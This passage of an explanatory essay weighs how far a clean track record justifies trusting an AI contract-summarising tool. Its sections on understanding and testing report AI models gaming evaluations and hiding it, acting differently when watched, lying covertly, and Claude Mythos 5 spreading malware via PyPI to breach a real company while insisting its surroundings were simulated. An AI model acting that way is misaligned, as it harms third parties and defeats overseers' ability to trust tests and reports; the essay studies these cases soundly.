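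How much a clean record proves also depends on how rare the failures in question are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which 520 prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model all fail to do so. If the question is whether the model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or 0.5%, the result is good evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by about 14 to 1. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

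### What a track record takes for granted

These calculations treat each check like drawing a ball from an urn, where a white ball is a correct summary and a black one is an error. They work if the person draws at random from the same urn each time, puts the ball back and stirs, and can see its colour. A real track record can fail each of these conditions.

**The tasks must be of the same kind.** Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from images of web pages. On chemicals with a single hazard statement, each model made no mistakes in its 18 to 20 runs. On chemicals with several, one model made no mistakes in 70 runs, another failed in 7 of 69, and the smallest failed in 30 of 70. Someone who had tested them only on the chemicals with a single statement would have thought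 all three equally good.

Engineers therefore weight failure rates by how people use a system, as *CUBICS* (2026) recommends for software in self-driving cars. The office could start by counting its checks separately for each type of contract. If only 4 of the 40 had handwritten amendments, the 95% limit for that type is 53%. How staff picked the 40 also matters. If they chose short contracts to save time, they know little about how the tool handles long ones.

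**The system must stay the same.** A vendor can replace the model behind a tool. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. But *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that carry over some of the old record's value when there is good reason to think the new version is an improvement. A tool can also change without an update. The urn calculation assumes that a program starts each task in the same state, which isn't true of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

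**Someone must notice the errors.** *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the example of a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports their colours at random, so the reports reveal nothing about the urn. Real checkers do better, but a clean check can still miss errors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of failures by ten code-writing models came after a clean run of local tests. More testing doesn't help with errors the check can never catch. Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They note that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubt was now often whether the test could recognise a failure.

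An imperfect checker can still save work if people audit it. Li and colleagues simulated testing on records of coding agents, using a cheap automatic checker and fully reliable checks on a random sample of sessions. This cut the average number of reliable checks needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943.

**The errors must be independent.** Tunctürk and colleagues ran each model about ten times on each chemical, which gave 267 usable results. But a model that misreads a page once will often misread it again, and all seven failures of the middle model came from one chemical. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that the 267 results are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent cases. Suppose the office's 40 contracts came from five suppliers, each with its own template. If the tool reads each template either always correctly or always wrongly, staff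 have made only five independent checks, and the 95% limit on the tool's error rate is 45% of templates.

If the parts of a system fail independently, testing each part can show that the whole is reliable in far fewer trials than testing the whole would take. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If they fail independently, the car should fail only about once in 100,000 encounters, and showing that by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 stops without a failure. Comparing the answers of three AI tools could give the office a similar but smaller gain, because the tools may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate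 teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose the office lets an AI agent handle whole renewals. It finds the contract, works out the deadline, writes to the supplier, reads the reply and updates the calendar, and each of these may take several steps. If every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds at an N-step renewal with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with 99% accuracy at each step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

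To complete 100 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 2,000 steps. Showing that it is this reliable would take nearly 6,000 checks of individual steps without an error, by the rule of three. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can complete about 690 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls below half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can let models complete much longer tasks.

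Real agents can do better than the formula predicts if they notice and correct their mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. One of them succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long. It succeeded on 22%, which could happen if it tended to stick with a wrong idea. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the formula as a useful starting point, not an established law, because long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. The office would therefore need to check some whole renewals as well as individual steps.

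The same results on separate steps can support very different conclusions about the whole task, depending on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, where failure is the good result. Testers divide the task into four stages and let the agent try each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, these results support the conclusion that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent would keep its completed stages, they support the same conclusion for only 10 attempts.

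### Russell's chicken

Relying on any track record means assuming that the future will be like the past in the ways that matter. In *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) illustrates the danger with a chicken. It expects food when it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead.

If the chicken had used the uniform prior after 100 days of meals, it would have put the chance of missing the next one at 1/102. The calculation would have been correct, but the chicken would have been wrong to assume that the risk was the same every day, because the man was presumably waiting for it to be big enough to eat. Li and colleagues make the general point that if a failure rate can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases provide no information about the next one.

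Saying that the future has usually been like the past doesn't justify trusting a track record, because that is just another track record. According to *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, some philosophers reply that learning from past cases is simply part of being reasonable, while others try to explain knowledge without induction. Russell relied on a general principle of induction, which he thought people could know without learning it from experience.

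The office can use its tool without settling this. Russell's doubt applies equally to whether the sun will rise and whether the next loaf of bread will be poisonous. It also applies to the clerk who would read the contracts if the tool didn't, so it gives the office no reason to prefer one to the other. Russell wanted only some reason to think such expectations will probably come true, not proof that they will.

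The chicken's mistake was to rely only on its own feedings. It would have learned much more from what happened to last year's chickens, or from why the man was feeding it. The office can get similar information by asking other customers what went wrong for them and asking the vendor when it plans to change the model. It can't foresee every change, and an AI tool may fail in ways that a person wouldn't, but the office can find out about some of the most likely problems.

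### When a record is enough

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the system and the evidence available. They said they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though readers often credited them with one. Whether a particular record is enough also depends on the error rate the office can accept, which depends on what errors and checks cost.

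Suppose the office will accept errors in up to one summary in 100. It then needs 299 clean checks of summaries chosen at random. To test the checker, the manager could plant 20 errors and count how many the checker finds. If she finds 18, the office needs roughly 330 clean checks instead. The office would also need to know whether the vendor changed the model during the checks, how many different templates the contracts used, and whether the next contracts will be of the same types. If it can't find these things out, more clean checks won't establish whether the tool will stay within the accepted error rate.

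The 40 checks the office already has fall far short of that standard. If the office could accept errors in one summary in ten, 40 checks would be enough with a checker who catches every error, but not with one who misses half of them.

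## Whether a lack of understanding or feeling makes a good record less telling

Suppose the office also has a clerk who summarises contracts by hand. Staff have checked 40 of her summaries and 40 of the tool's, and found no errors in either set. Should the tool's record count for less than hers?

A lack of understanding or feeling should not make the tool's record less telling if the next contracts are of the same types as those 40. After 40 contracts without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 7.2%, whether a person or a tool did the work.

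A clean record can be weaker evidence for a tool than for a clerk when the next contract is of a new type. Suppose that 95 in 100 clerks who make no mistakes with typed contracts also get handwritten amendments right, but only 60 in 100 such tools do. The same 40 clean checks are then a better reason to give the amendments to the clerk. The tool's record counts for less because of how clerks and tools have performed in the past, and this difference would disappear if tools caught up on amendments. Anyone who thinks a tool's record will keep counting for less has to explain why a lack of understanding, feeling or agency would keep producing such a gap.

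### Whether success carries over to new tasks

People who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve easier ones, so an employer who sees an accountant value a pension scheme correctly doesn't go on to test her addition. Employers can learn a lot from a short interview because people's abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. They would learn much less from an equally short test of a tool whose abilities came in unfamiliar combinations.

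Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about AI. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and they reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones.

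The models' abilities did not fit these patterns well. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

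A mismatch like this can make a more capable tool do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will give it single-variable problems too, and will get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

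Their best-known result is that, of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted people's expectations worst when wrong answers counted far more than right ones, although it fitted them best when the two counted equally. But the gap in the first case was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong. They had given both models' wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, so they were about equally bad at predicting either model's mistakes.

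A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the question about the clerk. Participants judged answers to school chemistry and logic questions, some given by people and some by models. They predicted a person's performance on another question more accurately than a model's. They didn't know which answers came from models, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. But only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the models are now more than two years old.

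### More capable, but not much more consistent

Models have become far more capable since then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest hacking tasks in a limited set. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

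AISI noted that AI still struggled with some tasks that people do quickly, while easily completing others that people find hard. Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts, but a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in only three out of ten, so the number of steps did not predict which attack would be harder for it.

Six out of ten also raises a more basic doubt, which is whether success today predicts success on the very same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers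 also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' software tools fail and changed the format of the data. They used twelve measures, in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result on every run, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the wording, software or data format changes.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
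- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that does.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but the average of the first three groups rose only slightly. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the general ones. Agents that could do a task often failed at it on another run. Most coped well with broken software, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. The agents' stated confidence did come much closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

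Part of the contrast between accuracy and consistency comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency of results. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. An agent that goes from never doing a task to usually doing it therefore gets a lower consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, to keep reliability separate from ability, and an agent that always fails is at least easy to plan around. But a flat consistency score doesn't mean the agents' records have stopped improving.

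The study compares models only with one another, so it can't show that a person with the same average would be steadier. A customer service worker would also have good and bad days, but she would be unlikely to handle "cancel my subscription" correctly and then fail at "end my plan". One would expect such failures from a system that responds to the wording of a request without fully grasping its meaning, and they are a fair reason to give a model's record less weight until someone has tested the model on varied wording.

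### Whether understanding is anything more

Someone could reply that all this evidence concerns skill, and that understanding is just skill that carries over to new cases. On this view, a tool that handled every variation of a notice clause correctly would understand notice clauses, and it would make no sense to ask whether it *really* did. Discounting a tool's record for a lack of understanding would just mean that nobody had tested the tool widely enough.

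Pritchard and others would disagree about what understanding is, but the reply seems right for an office that only wants correct summaries. Still, no test covers every possible case, so the office needs some reason to think the tool will also succeed in unchecked cases.

A clerk's explanation can supply that reason. If she can say why an amendment moves the deadline, she will probably get the next amendment right too. A model can write an equally good explanation, but it is less clear that it describes how the model reached its answer. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on later AISI tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems that way. A model that can do this doesn't need written steps for easier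 problems, so the steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it works.

A correct result may also come from a shortcut. AISI warns that a model that completes a difficult task may appear to have a capability when it actually exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. Every model AISI tested for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. People cheat on tests too, but an examiner has a fair idea of how a student might cheat.

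Models differ widely in how often they do this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the startup Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. Reducing trust in all AI models by the same amount would mean trusting Astra far too little or Gemini far too much.

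### Whether feeling adds evidence

A clerk who could lose her job over a wrong liability limit has a reason to read the clause twice. The tool has nothing to lose, and if Véliz is right that what cannot feel cannot value anything, it cannot care about the office's money either. But it also isn't greedy or tired, and it doesn't hold a grudge against a manager.

These differences affect how well each works, but the effects should already show up in their records. If the clerk's worry about her job makes her careful, that care helped to produce her 40 correct summaries. Counting the summaries as evidence and then trusting her more because she worries would count her care twice.

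The argument can be put more exactly. Suppose the office knows how well the clerk reads contracts and what incentives she has, including the things she cares about. If it then learned that caring about them feels like something to her, its forecast of her work shouldn't change:

P(correct | competence, incentives, feeling) = P(correct | competence, incentives)

In practice, nobody knows all of a person's incentives, so feeling can still be a clue to them. Suppose the clerk finds a clause that would let a supplier cut off heating to a care home the office manages. Her instructions don't mention such clauses, and nobody would blame her for leaving it out. She reports it anyway, because the thought of cold residents upsets her. The manager could expect this from knowing how people with ordinary sympathy react, but not from the clerk's 40 routine summaries.

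Feelings can also make a clerk less reliable. Fear of dismissal may lead a clerk to hide a mistake, and fraudsters have feelings too. It helps the manager to know that this particular clerk tends to speak up, and she could learn the same about the tool by giving it ten contracts with alarming clauses that its instructions don't cover and seeing whether it flags them. Once she had the results, knowing whether the tool felt anything would add little.

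Feeling may matter more when the stakes change. The clerk will probably take more care over a £500,000 liability than over a £500 one, so her record on small contracts may understate how well she does on large ones, or overstate it if pressure makes her panic. The tool has no worry or panic to change how it reads the clause, so its record on small contracts should carry over to large ones if the wording is similar.

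A lack of greed or malice is weaker reassurance than it may seem. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond their assigned exercises. They did the damage by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, which requires no ill will and, as far as anyone knows, no feeling.

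### Behaving differently during a test

A clerk on probation may work more carefully than she will once her job is safe. If she knew that staff would check those 40 summaries, the manager should be cautious about using them to predict her later work. This concern doesn't apply to a stapler, because it can't change how it works in response to being checked.

Some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The cars had no feelings or goals and were following a rule that engineers had written. Language models can also behave differently under test, even though no engineer wrote such a rule for them.

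AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, it found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not there is one. A model could recognise every test and still be perfectly predictable. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that Mythos 5.2 falls short of evaluation invariance. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, signs inside the model linked a choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. But cheema complains that Anthropic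 didn't say whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Evidence from other models is mixed. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. The model took more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. Test results obtained when the model's reasoning included these remarks would make it look safer than it was.

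OpenAI found the opposite in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Two of its researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models often wrote that they were being tested, and their success varied widely with the purpose they inferred. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should heed the warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the warnings were malicious instructions they should resist. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result shows that a test score can be too low as well as too high, so subtracting a fixed amount will not correct it.

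The office's 40 checks largely avoid this problem. Staff checked summaries of real contracts after the tool had written them, and nothing in a contract indicated whether anyone would check its summary. The problem is more likely to affect the vendor's published test results, because the vendor may have used invented contracts that look like a test.

### Four break-ins and the word "tool"

The four incidents that Anthropic investigated are more serious cases of models misjudging their situation. All took place during hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had set up the exercises wrongly.

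In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password or similar credential from one of them to get into a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

To find out how much that stated belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it continued about as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier steps, and these copies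 were much more likely to interpret the evidence as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

Anthropic was investigating its own product, but AISI found much the same in a separate incident during its own testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results for other companies' models.

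Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did serious harm about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

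The word "tool" doesn't fit these cases well. A person using a drill decides where and how to make the hole, but Mythos 5 chose its own means and changed them when they failed. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and when it couldn't pay for the phone number that most providers required, it found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. This is agency in the functional sense, and it makes a record of results less informative. An agent can get the result its user wanted by means the user would have forbidden, and a count of successes won't show which means it used.

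None of this implies sentience, because actions, written reasoning and responses to changed evidence could all occur in a system that feels nothing. A contract tool that only summarises documents has little room to choose how it pursues a goal. The concern would become more relevant if the office let an agent negotiate renewals.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be a larger version of the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, with current models. Researchers could give many people and AI systems the same short test, match people with AI systems that scored the same, and then give both groups new kinds of tasks. If the short test predicted the AI systems' later results as well as it predicted people's, a lack of understanding would be no reason to discount a record. If it predicted them less well, the difference would show how much to discount the record for those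 systems and tasks.

The effect of feeling is harder to isolate. Researchers would need two groups with the same ability and incentives, only one of which could feel, and nobody knows how to assemble them. They could still give people and AI tools tasks containing a serious problem that the instructions don't mention, like the clause about the care home, and compare how often each reports it. That would measure the practical benefit of human concern, but it couldn't separate feeling from the other differences between people and machines.

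To check for test awareness, researchers would have to keep the task the same, change only the signs that it was a test, and see whether the system did better or worse, or did the task in a different way. If AI systems did as well as people in all these comparisons, a critic could still say that the contract tool understands and feels nothing, but that would no longer be a reason to give its 40 correct summaries less weight than the clerk's.

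## Whether people's trust follows a system's actual accuracy

The office's 40 clean checks are evidence about the contract tool, but people don't always respond to evidence. Psychologists have tested this by giving people AI advisers and secretly controlling how often the advice is right. In these experiments, people's trust follows accuracy fairly well if they find out promptly which answers were correct. Otherwise, they rely on other signs, such as how confident the advice sounds.

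### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

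In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never with the rest. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how often the adviser had been right. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer, so students who ended up agreeing with the adviser had changed their minds.

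In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right. The gap between the always-right and never-right groups was clear, but with only about 40 students in each group, the smaller gaps could have been due to chance.

It is surprising that as many as 61% switched answers, since these students knew that the adviser had just been wrong four times in a row. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Part of the explanation is that they were very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But anyone who expected the adviser to be wrong again should have kept their original answer, and only 39% did.

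Trusting the adviser with the perfect record didn't help either. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whatever its record. When the adviser that had always been right did so, it persuaded 96% of students, who had no way of knowing that it would be wrong this time. Across all three groups, 51% of students had the fifth question right before the conversation and 47% had it right afterwards.

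### When nobody reveals the answer

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no reliable difference. It persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. The adviser also had a harder task, because the fifth question was now the one each student was most confident of having answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who saw the answers, 67% gave up their correct answer when the adviser had always been right until then, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Among students who didn't see the answers, 38% and 48% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

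People can be persuaded by a good argument from someone they don't trust. The third experiment therefore gave some students only a one-line hint that named an answer without any reasons, so they had little to judge except the source. Among students who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, 25% followed the hint from an always-right source and 6% followed it from an always-wrong one. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback therefore affected how students treated the source as well as how they judged its arguments.

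Students without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of the students it disagreed with, and the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53%. Yet by the fifth conversation, students followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, an employee who remembers a contract well might correct a wrong date in its summary, then copy a date from the summary of a contract she has never read.

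People were also much better at resisting false claims when they felt sure of their own answers. Combining results from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% confident in their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. That is a problem because people usually consult an AI tool about things they don't know. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade.

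### Whether trust grows or only falls

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained, but their first experiment seems to contradict this. When an adviser that was always right disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth.

That rise is weak evidence. The adviser disagreed with each student in only two of the first four conversations, so each percentage comes from about 20 people. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison. And because the adviser argued for true answers throughout, some students may have been responding to good arguments rather than its record. In the third experiment, the adviser's success rose even among students who never saw the correct answers.

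The fourth experiment was a better test. The participants were adults in the United States, all of them were shown the correct answers, and the researchers chose questions so that people were about equally confident at the start and the end. The adviser, now GPT-5, persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation and, after a perfect record, 90% in the fifth. The researchers had planned this comparison, and the increase was not statistically significant.

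But the comparison wasn't fair, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. True answers are easier to argue for, and the adviser argued for them in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the fifth. The researchers therefore used a different baseline, first conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer. It persuaded 74% of people in those conversations. By the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had a perfect record, but 55% if it had been right only half the time.

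On those figures, a perfect record raised trust by 16 points and a poor one lowered it by 19. The rise was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers included all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the adviser was telling the truth. Still, the evidence that trust starts high is much stronger than the evidence that it can only fall. If people begin by following the adviser about three-quarters of the time, a good record has little room to raise trust.

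That high starting point matters for whether a tool has earned trust, because people followed the adviser before they had any evidence of its accuracy. They may have relied on their experience with other AI tools, which could be reasonable, but that experience was no guide to an adviser that researchers had instructed to mislead them.

### AI advisers compared with human ones

Some people in the fourth experiment had a human adviser. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human one 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more than the human. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 51% of people after being right every time and 45% after being right half the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

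The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so the results don't show that people would trust the contract tool more than an experienced clerk. About half the time, the human advisers had to argue against the answer they had first given. Their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. People may not trust an adviser much more after seeing that it was right if its explanation made no sense.

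The AI's advantage probably came mainly from the quality of its arguments, and the result doesn't show a preference for machines. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they changed their answers about as often as those who thought it was a person.

### Learning from feedback

Four conversations give people little practice at judging a system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds. In each round, people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw which colour an AI thought had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They said whether they thought the AI was right, then learned whether it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

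People with an overconfident AI learned to allow for it. Their judgments of whether the AI was right were correct in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. People with an underconfident AI improved about as much. A third group had an AI that was more likely to be right when it was *less* confident. They improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them were still judging the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. In the other groups, fewer than 15% of people did that badly.

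Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. At the start, b was about 0.6 and w about 0.7, so when the AI said it was 60% confident, people gave it about a 70% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so people gave it only about a 30% chance of being right when it said it was 60% confident.

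In this model, people adjust b and w after each round according to how far v was from 1 if the AI was right, or from 0 if it was wrong. They can't make this adjustment if nobody tells them whether the AI was right. That would explain why the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' second experiment treated good and bad advisers alike.

Even with feedback, trust can be slow to recover. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, set up a betting game with 60 invented quiz questions. People saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the AI's answer was right.

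When the system behaved normally throughout, people's bets rose as they learned to read its confidence. For another group, the system gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the tenth question and then returned to normal. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and their judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Five correct answers with low stated confidence reduced people's trust less.

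Some of this caution was sensible, because people couldn't know that the fault was over, and a system that has been confidently wrong five times may do it again. But the caution also cost them money. After the bad answers, they won about 4 cents per question, while people who had seen no fault won 5.2 cents.

People sometimes avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it would do better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. The same people could also make the opposite error of continuing to follow an adviser that is always wrong, because they may react too strongly to a mistake they see and not at all to mistakes they don't see. For example, office staff might trust the contract tool through several errors that nobody noticed, then go back to a clerk who makes more mistakes once the tool causes them to miss one expensive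 deadline.

### Trust when there is nothing to learn from

Trust can also rise when nobody has checked the tool's accuracy. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After each exchange with the model, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Their trust rose by about 0.11 points per exchange, or about half a point over an average session. Their confidence that they could write the essay alone fell by about the same amount.

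However, trust stayed roughly stable for 76.5% of people and rose by at least two points for 15.6%. Those whose trust rose had started at an average of 4.0 out of 7, and those whose trust was stable at about 6.0. The scale partly explains this difference, since someone who starts at 6 can't go up by two points.

The researchers didn't vary how good the model's help was, and an essay has no single correct answer to compare that help with. The results therefore can't show whether the increase was a sensible response to useful suggestions or whether people were simply getting used to the model.

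In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a second score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't show them to participants. People's trust averaged about 70 out of 100. The researchers found no evidence that trust became better calibrated with experience, but the statistical models that would have tested this most directly didn't give reliable results.

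Each person saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. Which set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in individual predictions and the AI's accuracy. What the researchers had told them about the AI beforehand explained only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people were noticing how well the AI performed.

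But the 31% doesn't show that, because the set of images could explain much of the variation in calibration even if nobody noticed how well the AI performed. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70, whatever they saw. People whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, while people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points out. The set of images would then explain all the variation in calibration. The trust ratings themselves are more informative. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in those, so any effect of the AI's performance on trust was probably small.

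### What people go by instead

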